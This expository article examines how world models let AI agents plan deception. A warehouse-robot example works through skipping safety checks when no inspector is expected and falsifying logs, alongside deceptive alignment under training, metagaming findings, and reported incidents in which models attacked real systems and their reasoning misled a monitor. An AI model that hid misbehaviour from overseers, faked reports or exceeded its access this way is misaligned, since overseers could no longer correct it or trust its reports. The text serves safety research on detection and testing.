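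Their first example is a game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It earns 2 if the other player does not attack, and another 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The other player wants to attack only a weak signaller, but sees only whether it defends or retreats. A weak signaller that retreats is attacked and earns 1. If it defends, the other player believes it is strong and does not attack, so it earns 2. If the other player were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and earn 3, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. It also does not believe it is strong, because it would defend whatever its type. All three conditions therefore hold, and Sahbane and colleagues' program verifies them by going through every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

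Other definitions differ on whether deception must succeed or be intentional. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* also counts failed attempts. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, do not require intention. They ask whether a signal leads the receiver to a belief that differs from the sender's and to an action that benefits the sender. To separate deception from error, they check whether the false signal becomes more likely when it benefits the sender, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether it changes what the receiver does. A robot that reports wrong readings at random because of a faulty sensor would not meet this standard. A robot could meet it without a world model if it had learned by trial and error to report wrongly whenever that benefited it, but a world model lets an agent plan a deception it has never tried.

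### What a planner has to predict

To plan a deception, the warehouse robot needs three predictions about whoever oversees it:

- **What the overseer will observe.** For example, a manager will see the log entry for the safety check but not the check itself.
- **What the overseer will conclude.** A manager who reads "check done" will think that the brakes are in order.
- **What the overseer will do.** The manager will leave the robot in service and not send for a mechanic.

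If *a* is the robot's action, *o* the overseer's observation, *b* the resulting belief and *d* the decision, the predictions combine into

P(d | a) = Σ P(d | b) P(b | o) P(o | a)

where the sum runs over all observations and beliefs. If the model leaves out the effect of log entries on the manager, a true and a false entry appear to have the same consequences, and the planner has no reason to prefer the false one. However, the model does not need an explicit account of the manager's beliefs. In a routine case, it can learn directly from past logs that "check done" leads to no visit from a mechanic. Predicting beliefs becomes more useful in situations that the logs do not cover.

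Accurate predictions do not give the robot a goal that the false belief would serve. Chen and colleagues argue that deception occurs only when an incentive, a capability and a trigger are all present. The capabilities they list include world-modelling, theory of mind, planning and the ability to carry out the plan. Incentives come from training data, badly specified rewards, or goals that the agent has learned in place of the intended ones. Triggers include gaps in supervision.

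### The inspector's visits

Suppose skipping the check saves time worth 1, and the robot loses 20 if an inspector sees it skip. If the robot expects an inspection with probability *p*, its expected gain from skipping is 1 − 20*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 0.05.

Inspectors come on 10% of days, and on those days a visitor's pass is ready for them at reception. Other visitors get passes too, so there is one at reception on 20% of days in all. The chance of an inspection is therefore 50% on days with a pass and zero on other days. The table compares three world models that the robot might have learned.

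| Predicted chance of inspection | Days on which the robot skips | True average gain per day | Skips that inspectors see | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every day | None | 0 | None | 0.090 |
| 50% with a pass, 0% without | 80% | 0.8 | None | 0.050 |
| 2% every day | All | −1 | One day in ten | 0.096 |

The coarse model in the first row is calibrated but ignores the pass, and the robot always complies. With the accurate model in the second row, which has the best Brier score, the robot skips the check on four days out of five, and no inspector ever sees it skip. The model in the third row is wrong and leads to the most skipping, but the chance that 30 days pass without an inspector noticing is only 4%. Ranking the models by Brier score would therefore put the one that leads to hidden skipping first and the only one that leads to compliance second.

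So far, the robot with the accurate model has shown evaluation-conditioned behaviour. It skips checks when nobody is watching, but it has not made anyone believe that it did today's check. It would do that if it also logged the skipped check as done. Suppose that a manager reads the log every evening and that admitting a skip brings a penalty of 20, the same as when an inspector sees it. On a day without a pass, an honest entry after a skip gives 1 − 20 = −19, while a false entry gives 1. The robot makes the false entry to keep the manager from acting, since it would have no reason to prefer that entry if the manager were certain to do nothing. The manager falsely believes that the robot did the check, but the robot does not believe this. Its driving shows that it doesn't if, for example, it brakes earlier on days when it has skipped the check.

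A larger penalty would not help, because the robot would still expect no penalty on a day when the chance of an inspection is zero, as it is on any day without a pass. Making the visits unpredictable would help. If inspectors still came on 10% of days but chose them at random and left no sign at reception, even a perfect model would predict only a 10% chance each day, and the robot would do every check. The danger in the second row therefore comes from the inspection schedule as much as from the model. The robot with the coarse model also behaves well only while skipping is worth little. If a busier warehouse raised the value of skipping to 3, the threshold would rise to 0.15, and a robot that expected a 10% chance of inspection would skip every day.

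### When the overseer is the training process

Hubinger and colleagues described a special case of this problem, called deceptive alignment, in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). In this case, the overseer is the training process. The agent has learned a goal that differs from the one its developers intended, and it predicts that training would change it if it pursued that goal openly. It therefore behaves as the developers want until it expects that training can no longer change it.

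For example, suppose that a robot cares about saving time and that engineers watch every check during 30 days of training. If it skips one, it gains 1, and the engineers then retrain it until it no longer wants to skip. If it complies for 30 days and skips every day after its release, the plan is worth

γ³⁰ / (1 − γ)

by the robot's present goal, assuming that nobody checks on it later. With γ = 0.99, this is about 74, so waiting pays. With γ = 0.8, it is about 0.006, so the robot skips at once and training corrects it. Deceptive alignment therefore requires a goal that extends beyond the end of training, as well as correct predictions about how training works and when it stops.

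Apollo Research uses a broader definition, under which an AI is deceptively aligned if it has misaligned goals and uses strategic deception to achieve them. The definition covers monitoring after release as well as training, since developers often keep retraining and supervising a system already in use. It also compares the agent's goals with its designers' goals rather than with the training objective. Apollo Research reserves the term for behaviour that persists under pressure to behave otherwise. If an instruction to be honest stops the deception, the system has shown an instance of deceptively aligned behaviour but is not deceptively aligned.

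This definition includes a system that never misbehaves. A deceptively aligned system will always act as intended if it knows that its designers' controls would certainly catch any misstep. It may be safe in practice, but its safety depends on the controls. Apollo Research recommends that developers also study the training data and earlier versions of a system, because tests of the finished system could miss deceptive alignment.

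### Does deception come from accurate or inaccurate models?

Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, argues that agents with accurate world models are more capable of deceptive alignment because they can simulate the consequences of their own actions. The second row of the inspection table describes this case. Parmar does not demonstrate the claim, since the paper's experiments test how disturbed inputs affect a model's predictions and actions.

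Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, reach stable deception from the opposite direction, through wrong beliefs. In their model, an agent chooses between an honest action worth V_H and a deceptive one, which is worth V_S if it succeeds and V_F if it fails. The agent prefers deception if it believes that the chance of detection is below

p_critical = (V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F)

In the warehouse, V_S = 1, V_H = 0 and V_F = 1 − 20 = −19, which gives the threshold of 0.05 again. Xu and colleagues assume that the true chance is above the threshold, so honesty is the better choice. However, the agent's model can only represent chances within a certain range. If the agent tries deception often enough, it settles on the value in that range closest to the truth. There are three cases:

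- **The whole range is below the threshold.** The agent always deceives. If the robot's model allows only values from 0 to 0.02 and the true chance is 0.10, the robot settles on 0.02 and goes on skipping however often inspectors catch it.
- **The range includes values on both sides of the threshold.** The agent may remain honest, but an honest agent gets no data about the risk of deception. Nothing in its experience rules out an optimistic belief, so it may also try deception. Only then does it learn that deception does not pay.
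- **The whole range is above the threshold.** The agent is always honest, whatever the true chance.

They find a similar trap in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Suppose that users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of honest correction 80% of the time, but in the agent's model the two figures must add up to 100%. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval and infers that correction would get 40%, so it never tries correction. An agent that always corrects users sees 80% approval and infers that agreement would get 20%. Either habit can last, although an agent with an accurate model would choose honest correction.

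Accuracy leads to honesty in these examples because honesty earns more reward. Xu and colleagues note that an agent will deceive if it knows the true chance of detection and that chance is below the threshold. The robot is in this position on days without a pass. Xu and colleagues' theorem is therefore compatible with Parmar's argument. With an accurate model, the agent can work out whether deception earns more than honesty, which depends on the rewards and the oversight. An inaccurate model can lead it to choose whichever of the two earns less.

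The theorem also leaves out much of what makes an act deceptive. It doesn't include an overseer with beliefs, so the "deceptive" action could equally be speeding past a police camera. It also assumes that the chance of detection is the same every day, so it cannot describe a robot that behaves differently when it sees signs of an inspection.

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families, all released by 2025. In each round, a model chose between an honest action worth 10 and a deceptive one worth 100 if it succeeded and −100 if it was detected. Deception therefore had the higher expected value when the chance of detection was below the threshold of 90/200 = 0.45. Instructions at the start gave the model one of three outlooks, corresponding to a belief that this chance was at most 0.1, at least 0.9, or between 0.1 and 0.6.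 The researchers set the true chance at 11 values from 0 to 1 and ran 50 rounds at each, showing the model a record of the last 10 rounds. They repeated the whole experiment 10 times.

Models with the optimistic outlook deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain. Models with the pessimistic outlook almost never did, even when the true chance of detection was zero. With the middle outlook, deception became rarer as the risk of detection rose, but often continued above 0.45. These results match the three cases. However, the researchers put the beliefs into the instructions, and the models updated them only from the text in their context. A model told that detection is very unlikely may keep deceiving after repeated failures simply because it is following its instructions. The experiment does not show that agents form such fixed beliefs about their overseers during training.

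Xu and colleagues propose building agents that cannot believe the risk is below the threshold. For the warehouse robot, engineers would have to make the model wrong about inspectors while keeping it right about everyone else who comes through the doorway. They would also have to allow for changes in the threshold. A model that allows only risk estimates above 0.06 keeps the robot honest when skipping is worth 1. If skipping is worth 3, the threshold rises to 0.15. A robot that tries skipping will then settle on the true risk of 0.10 and keep skipping, because 0.10 is below the threshold.

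### Language models that think about their overseers

Language models offer some evidence on whether training makes agents pay attention to oversight. The network that holds their knowledge of overseers also chooses their actions, and many write out their reasoning before they act. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, examines "metagaming", which is reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring that lie outside the story a task presents. It includes mistaken guesses about how a test works.

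The researchers compared versions of the reasoning model o3 from different points in reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no alignment tests. Over the same period, the model did not get significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked directly. Training seems to have made its reasoning mention evaluation more often without making it more accurate at recognizing evaluation, so an accuracy test alone would have missed the change.

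The increase also depended on incentives. In one test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would prevent its release, while in a control version, scoring below the threshold would prevent it. Reasoning about evaluation increased significantly during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform.

Metagaming is not itself deception, and its relation to bad behaviour varied. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of this training and release, and the rate of metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the model now acts well for good reasons or has stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In the test about blocking release, both rates rose over the same period, metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to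 10.8%. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns.

OpenAI is concerned that a model may behave well only when it believes someone is monitoring it. Such a model would behave well in tests and in closely watched uses, but elsewhere its behaviour would depend on whether it noticed that no one was monitoring it.

### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

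A model's wrong belief about its surroundings can also contribute to harm, as Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The report covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

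To test whether the model could recognise that the system was real, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each piece of output from the incident without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the incoming evidence as real for only 1% of its actions. A second, unreleased model judged 66% of its evidence to be real when it saw each piece separately, but only 31% during the incident. Good predictions on isolated examples therefore don't show that an agent will act on the same knowledge during a task.

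It is unclear what Mythos 5 believed. Anthropic first reported that the models appeared to attack real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation, but later judged that claim too strong to base on what the models wrote. Under Sahbane and colleagues' definition, the model believed it was in a simulation only if it would have acted differently after observing that it was not. Anthropic tested this by replaying the incident with changed evidence. Adding one line that plainly said the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route in every replay. Weaker evidence made little difference to its actions, which looks more like indifference than a sincere mistake.

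Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, but the model's reasoning still misled a monitoring system. When the monitor read both the reasoning and the actions, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had this effect whether or not the model intended it, so a developer who waits for proof of deception may overlook statements that are just as misleading.

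### Paired tests

Engineers can look for evaluation-conditioned behaviour by running the same task twice, once with a sign of observation and once without. Everything else should stay the same, including the starting situation, the rewards and the difficulty of the task. The result is the difference between two rates:

Δ = (violations without the sign) − (violations with the sign)

In the warehouse, engineers would put a pass on the reception desk in half the trials and record every check with a hidden sensor. The robot with the accurate model would skip every check when there is no pass and none when there is one, so Δ = 100%. For the other two robots, Δ = 0, because one always complies and the other always skips. Δ doesn't distinguish these two robots, so engineers need to report both skip rates as well as the difference.

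Anthropic's replays work in a similar way. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, evidence of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real, from about 11% to 88%, but the rate at which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. This shows why engineers should measure whether the agent notices the evidence as well as how it acts. If the stated belief had not changed either, the evidence might have been too faint for the model to notice.

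In another comparison, researchers interrupted Mythos 5 and asked whether its actions might be doing real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers normally, and in 27% when they described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. The effect is modest, but it suggests that the model's answers depended partly on who it expected to read them.

Paired tests can also show which of a model's beliefs affects its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. In unmodified replays, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding more evidence that the company was real left the rate at about 67%, while a notice forbidding access lowered it to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. An explicit instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. A test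 that varied only the evidence that the company was real would have missed the effect of the model's belief that it had permission.

A large difference is strong evidence that behaviour depends on the sign, but a difference of zero is much weaker evidence that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is watching. The engineers may have varied the wrong sign, for example by moving the pass when the robot had learned to look for the inspector's car. The test may also lack the incentive that matters in real use. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never combined mixed signs of reality with an exercise that had no permitted solution, and they did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. The robot with the coarse model passes the test only because it has not yet learned about the pass, so engineers have to repeat the test whenever the model learns from new data.

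Small samples add to the problem. If a robot skips no checks in 100 trials without a pass, engineers can be 95% confident only that it skips less than about 3% of such checks. At that rate, it could still skip almost nine checks over the 292 days a year without a pass.

The most basic difficulty is that the "unobserved" half of a test is also observed, so an agent that recognises the test will comply in both halves. Suppose that engineers think there is a 10% chance that their robot complies only when watched, and that any other robot would certainly pass. If such a robot would recognise 5% of tests and fail the rest, a pass lowers the 10% to about 0.6%. If it would recognise 80% of tests, a pass lowers the 10% only to about 8%. A more accurate world model can make tests easier to recognise, so a pass may become weaker evidence as the model improves.

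## Recovering a world model from an agent that was not given one

A robot trained with a model-free method such as Q-learning may still learn to predict the effects of its actions if that raises its reward. Engineers therefore can't rely on such methods to keep a robot from having an accurate world model, which could help it work out when inspectors are watching. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model. The proof also provides a procedure for extracting the model.

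### Agents and goals in the theorem

The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities must stay the same over time. The agent must be able to reach any state from any other. It sees the whole state, takes a goal as input, and always picks the same action for the same history and goal.

A simple goal is a set of desired states or actions that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose depth *n* is the number of goals in it. An agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

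The agent can be imperfect. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every composite goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. If δ = 0.2 and the best policy achieves a goal 50% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

### Inferring a probability from a choice

Suppose that engineers want to know what the warehouse robot has learned about the doorway. To fit the assumptions, suppose also that nothing is hidden behind the door and that a person steps out purely by chance on 2% of entries. The engineers give the robot a composite goal with two incompatible options:

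- Turn left first, then enter the short aisle 50 times, with a person stepping out at most *k* times.
- Turn right first, then enter the short aisle 50 times, with a person stepping out more than *k* times.

The robot's first turn commits it to one option. The engineers note the turn and stop the robot before it enters the aisle. They then repeat the question with a higher *k*.

At k = 0, the chance that nobody steps out in 50 entries is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so a competent robot turns right. At k = 1, the chance that at most one person steps out is 74%, so it turns left. The robot switches at k* = 1, so the engineers estimate the risk as 1/50 = 0.02. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives them all of P̂.

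To see why this works in general, let X be the number of times that a transition with probability P occurs in N attempts. The agent can always return to the starting state, and the goals have no deadline, so the rest of the environment doesn't affect the best possible chance of success. X then follows a binomial distribution, and the two options have best chances of P(X ≤ k) and P(X > k). An agent with a failure rate of δ may choose the worse option, but only if its best chance is at least 1 − δ times that of the better one. If the agent switches at k*, then

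P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

With δ = 0, both limits are one half, so k* is the median of X. A higher δ lets k* drift from the middle of the distribution, but not far into the tails. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the chance that X is at least *t* standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. Combining this with the two limits gives t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The standard deviation of X is √(NP(1 − P)), so

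|k* − NP| ≤ √( NP(1 − P) / (1 − δ) )

Dividing by N gives the error of the estimate P̂ = k*/N. Each attempt consists of two simple goals, which are to take the action in the right state and to get the specified outcome. The first turn adds one more, so n = 2N + 1. Replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The factor of 2 arises because the appendix states the bound in terms of attempts and the main text states it in terms of goal depth. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it keeps to that rate over long enough goals. At δ = 0.9, for example, *n* − 1 has to be ten times as large as at δ = 0 for the same accuracy. The proof uses only about *n* of the composite goals for each transition, so the agent doesn't have to be competent at every goal.

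### Common events and rare hazards

The table shows the bound for an optimal agent (δ = 0) and 50 attempts (n = 101). The last column gives the estimate k*/50 that the engineers would obtain.

| True probability | Largest possible error under the bound | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0 |

For a probability of 0.01, the possible error is larger than the probability. Any transition with a probability below about 0.014 gets an estimate of zero, because it is more likely than not to be absent from 50 attempts. A robot could therefore be optimal at all of these goals and give the same answers whether the risk was 0.012 or zero, even though, with the warehouse's rewards, the short aisle is the wrong choice once the risk exceeds 0.01. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with limited depth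 or a non-zero failure rate may not need to learn such rare transitions.

Guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of the true probability would take a goal depth of about 19,800 for an event with probability 0.01, and about 200 million for a one-in-a-million accident.

Two details make the estimates even less reliable for hazards. The published pseudocode starts at k = 1 instead of 0 and returns (k* − ½)/N, so with 50 attempts it would give 0.01 for both the doorway and a solid wall. If the failure rate is above about 0.43, the robot may turn left at k = 0 even though the risk is 0.02, which makes the estimate zero.

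A cautious robot can also mislead the engineers. If it refuses every plan in which people step into its path, it will always turn left, and the engineers will estimate the risk as zero. The theorem doesn't apply to this robot, because it fails some of the goals completely, but the engineers couldn't tell from its answers alone whether it was cautious or ignorant.

The procedure works much better for common events, including some that matter for deception. In the inspection example, a robot that has learned what the visitor's pass signals would give estimates of about 0.5 for days with a pass and 0 for other days, while one that only knows the average would give 0.1 for both. With 50 attempts, engineers could easily tell the two apart, provided that the robot pursues the test goals competently rather than answering badly to hide what it knows.

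### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures so that the goals don't have to list every possible order of outcomes. The test environment was randomly generated, with 20 states, 5 actions and at most 5 possible outcomes for each action in each state. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities for some of the settings.

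| Goal depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped the experienced agents most, and nearly all the gain came by a depth of 50. Beyond that, the agent's own knowledge probably limited the accuracy of the recovered model. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each combination of state and action about 100 times on average, so its estimate of a probability of 0.2 is typically off by about 0.03.

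Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any useful δ. The procedure still worked on average, which makes the result more relevant to real agents. However, the agents planned with an explicit model that the procedure couldn't access, so the experiment shows that behaviour can reveal a model known to exist. It doesn't test whether a model-free agent has one. Even the best average error, 0.031, is larger than the risk at the doorway.

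### Weaker assumptions

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) helps to explain why the experiment worked. A low average failure rate is enough to recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, even if the agent sometimes acts at random. But in an environment with 2,000 possible transitions, an agent could fail every goal about one of them, such as going through the doorway, and its average failure rate would rise by only 0.0005.

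*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a non-optimal agent that follows a fixed, memoryless policy for each goal can't keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 1 on all goals as depth increases. Its procedure therefore assesses one transition at a time and requires competence only on goals about that transition. With 50 attempts and no failures, the procedure's error is at most 0.0098. However, it takes the transition's true probability as an input and certifies the agent only if the agent's choices are consistent with that probability. Engineers who have measured the risk at the doorway from footage could use the procedure to check whether the robot's choices reflect that risk, but not to discover an unknown one.

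Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise, if δ is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two sequences are enough for deterministic agents, whereas the original goals have to cover all of the roughly 10¹⁵ orders in which 50 attempts can succeed and fail. With the simpler goals, the error falls faster with depth, in proportion to log *n*/*n* instead of 1/√*n*, but rare hazards are harder to detect. To test for a small risk, the robot chooses between a goal of one person stepping out and a goal of 50 clear entries in a row. It prefers the clear entries whenever the risk is below about 0.056, and the estimate is then zero, so this version would miss the risk at the doorway.

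### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

The bound is useless at a depth of 1, and a second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that no better procedure exists for agents that optimize only for the next step. Such an agent can be optimal if it can identify the action most likely to produce each set of outcomes, even if it has no estimate of how likely those outcomes are.

For example, suppose the robot's only goals concern what happens immediately after it enters an aisle. If a person is equally likely to step out in every aisle, any choice is optimal, whether that probability is 0, 0.02 or 1. Whatever choices an optimal agent makes, they are consistent with an environment like this, so the engineers can't rule out any value for the probability of a single transition.

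This only means that good performance at immediate goals isn't evidence of a world model. A short-sighted agent may still learn one for other reasons, such as a training target that rewards prediction.

### Limits of the result

The theorem is about what information the policy contains. It doesn't show that the network stores the transition probabilities in a form that someone could find by inspecting it, or that the agent uses them when it plans. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they don't prove how the agent uses the model or what it knows in a deeper sense.

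The recovered numbers describe the real environment because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds there. If engineers assume instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, right or wrong. An accident investigator would want to recover the beliefs, because they would show whether the robot underestimated the risk at the doorway. But the investigator must then assume that the robot has such beliefs and acts on them consistently.

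The procedure also needs an agent that accepts new goals, because a robot with one fixed task reveals much less about its environment. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), an optimal policy for one reward contains *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is here the number of states and *m* the number of actions. In an environment the size of the experiment's, that is 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, far too few to specify 2,000 transition probabilities. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that must infer their task from experience. Such an agent's information about the world has to be in its memory, so engineers can't extract it by changing a goal input.

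The method is also hard to scale. Asking 50 questions about each of the 2,000 transitions in the small test environment takes 100,000 questions. A binary search for the switch would reduce this to about 12,000. But the number of transitions grows with the square of the number of states, and a robot with a camera can receive more different images than anyone could list. Engineers would have to group the images into a few states such as "person in the aisle", and the theorem doesn't guarantee that transitions between such groups have fixed probabilities.

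Richens and colleagues leave open whether their theorem holds in partly hidden environments. Cifuentes proves that it does if the goals refer to the true states, including ones the agent can't see. The agent can then succeed by moving at random, without knowing when it has succeeded. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may act optimally without knowing the hidden probabilities. Nayebi shows that an agent with low average failure on suitable prediction tasks must still distinguish, in its memory, between histories that lead to clearly different predictions. For example, a robot that does well on tasks that depend on whether the lamp at the warehouse door was lit must remember whether it was, but engineers can't necessarily recover the probabilities of what happens behind the door.

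### Models that emerge from missing observations

Experiments show how a network can learn a predictive model without a prediction target. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) used a method called observational dropout. At each step, the agent saw the real environment only with some probability. Otherwise it saw the output of a second network, which received the previous observation and action. Training adjusted both networks only to increase reward, so the second network learned to predict only to the extent that this helped the agent.

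The agent could still swing up a pole on a cart and balance it when it saw only one real observation in ten. Freeman and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the second network and moved them to the real task. The best of these policies swung the pole up but balanced it only briefly. With the same number of units, the second network could be more useful for training such policies than a model trained to predict, but a predictive model ten times as wide removed the advantage. When the agent saw most real observations, it didn't need a useful model of the dynamics, so the second network didn't learn one.

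The emergent models were wrong in places where errors reduced reward only slightly. One model predicted that the pole would balance at a tilt. In a grid world with apples and fires, a typical model made reliable predictions when the agent moved down or right, but not up or left. In a racing game, a model predicted a bend that wasn't there until a real observation corrected it. A model-free warehouse robot could learn a good model of the aisles it uses and a poor one of everything else.

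### Planning inside a model-free agent

Stronger evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game over 250 million steps without an explicit world model. Its recurrent network has three layers and does three rounds of computation before each move.

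Researchers used probes to read two predictions from the network's internal activity for each square of the board. One was whether the agent would step onto the square again, and from which direction. The other was whether it would push a box off the square, and in which direction. The probes did far better with the network's activity than with the board alone, so the network had done much of the prediction itself. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In several examples, the network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaced a blocked route.

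Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's predictions to see whether its behaviour would change too. They used 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they also tried adding random patterns of similar strength. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

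| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The network therefore used these predictions to choose its moves, which the theorem of Richens and colleagues can't establish. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes that the probes read from the network became more accurate. During training, extra waiting time began to help the agent solve more puzzles only once the probes could read the routes well.

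The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it consists mainly of examples. The network's layout also matches the board square by square, which probably makes such plans easier for the agent to learn and for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

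### Models of the environment, the agent and the two together

The routes in the Sokoban network predict what the agent will do and what will follow. That differs from a model of what would happen after any possible push. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three kinds of model:

- An environment model predicts observations from actions. In the warehouse, it gives the chance that a person steps out if the robot enters the short aisle.
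- An agent model predicts actions from observations, such as whether the robot will skip its safety check when there is no pass at reception.
- A joint model predicts the actions and observations that will occur when this agent acts in this environment.

A complete model of the environment can be far larger than a joint model of the agent and environment. In one example, the agent can either flip a hidden coin or leave it alone, and after each action it gets an unreliable reading of the coin. A complete environment model has to cover agents that leave the coin alone for any number of steps. Each new reading would change the probability of heads, so that model needs infinitely many states. But the agent in the example has only three memory states and never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row, so the joint model needs only five states.

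Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact representation learned from an agent's own behaviour may describe only the joint process, and so not cover actions that the agent never takes. Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers an environment model because it gives the agent goals that require unusual actions, and the theorem assumes that the agent is competent at those goals too. Without that competence, a robot that always takes the long aisle could predict all its own trips correctly and have learned nothing about the doorway. If a fallen shelf then blocked the long aisle, the engineers could not tell from those accurate predictions whether the robot could use the short one safely.

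## Inspecting what the model represents

Engineers with access to the robot's network can inspect it for facts that the robot's ordinary trips may never reveal. The table lists six kinds of content to look for.

| Content | If the model lacks it | If the model has it |
|---|---|---|
| People and hazards | The planner can't avoid them. | The planner can avoid them, provided that its objective counts the harm. |
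| Irreversible outcomes | A serious injury looks like a short delay. | The robot can prefer plans that it can still reverse. |
| The reward channel (the sensors, software or people that produce the reward) | The robot can't plan to tamper with its reward, though it may learn to by trial and error. | The robot can compare tampering with doing the task. |
| Overseers and their checks | The robot can't plan around inspections, or foresee that a mechanic needs a warning. | The robot can help the people who check it, or work out when nobody is looking. |
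| The shutdown mechanism | The robot may block the stop button by accident. | The robot can keep the button clear, or keep people away from it. |
| The agent itself | The robot takes no account of its worn brakes. | The robot can brake earlier, and can also predict that retraining would change it. |

If the world model doesn't represent people or irreversible outcomes, engineers should repair it. Finding that it represents an inspector's schedule is harder to interpret, because deception also requires an incentive, and the robot may use the schedule only to avoid obstructing the inspector.

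### Decoding predictions

The simplest method is to turn a prediction into something people can view or read. DreamerV3's decoder turns latent states into images, and a language world model already predicts text. Suppose engineers decode many rollouts of a trip down the short aisle, and a person steps out in some of them. If the decoder has no other input and adds no randomness, the difference must come from the latent states, so the model represents the person.

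A decoded image of an empty aisle is weaker evidence of what the model represents, because the decoder may leave out a small lamp that the latent state records. The image also shows only what the camera would see, which may differ from what happens. Some models instead predict object positions or which parts of space will be occupied. Wang and colleagues note that this makes the geometry more explicit, but such models can still miss rare or hidden objects.

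### Training probes

A probe is a small predictor trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. Engineers record latent states *z* together with the true value *y* of the fact, such as the distance to the nearest person. They leave the network unchanged and fit only the probe, which in the linear case is

ŷ = w · z + b

They then score it on new recordings:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

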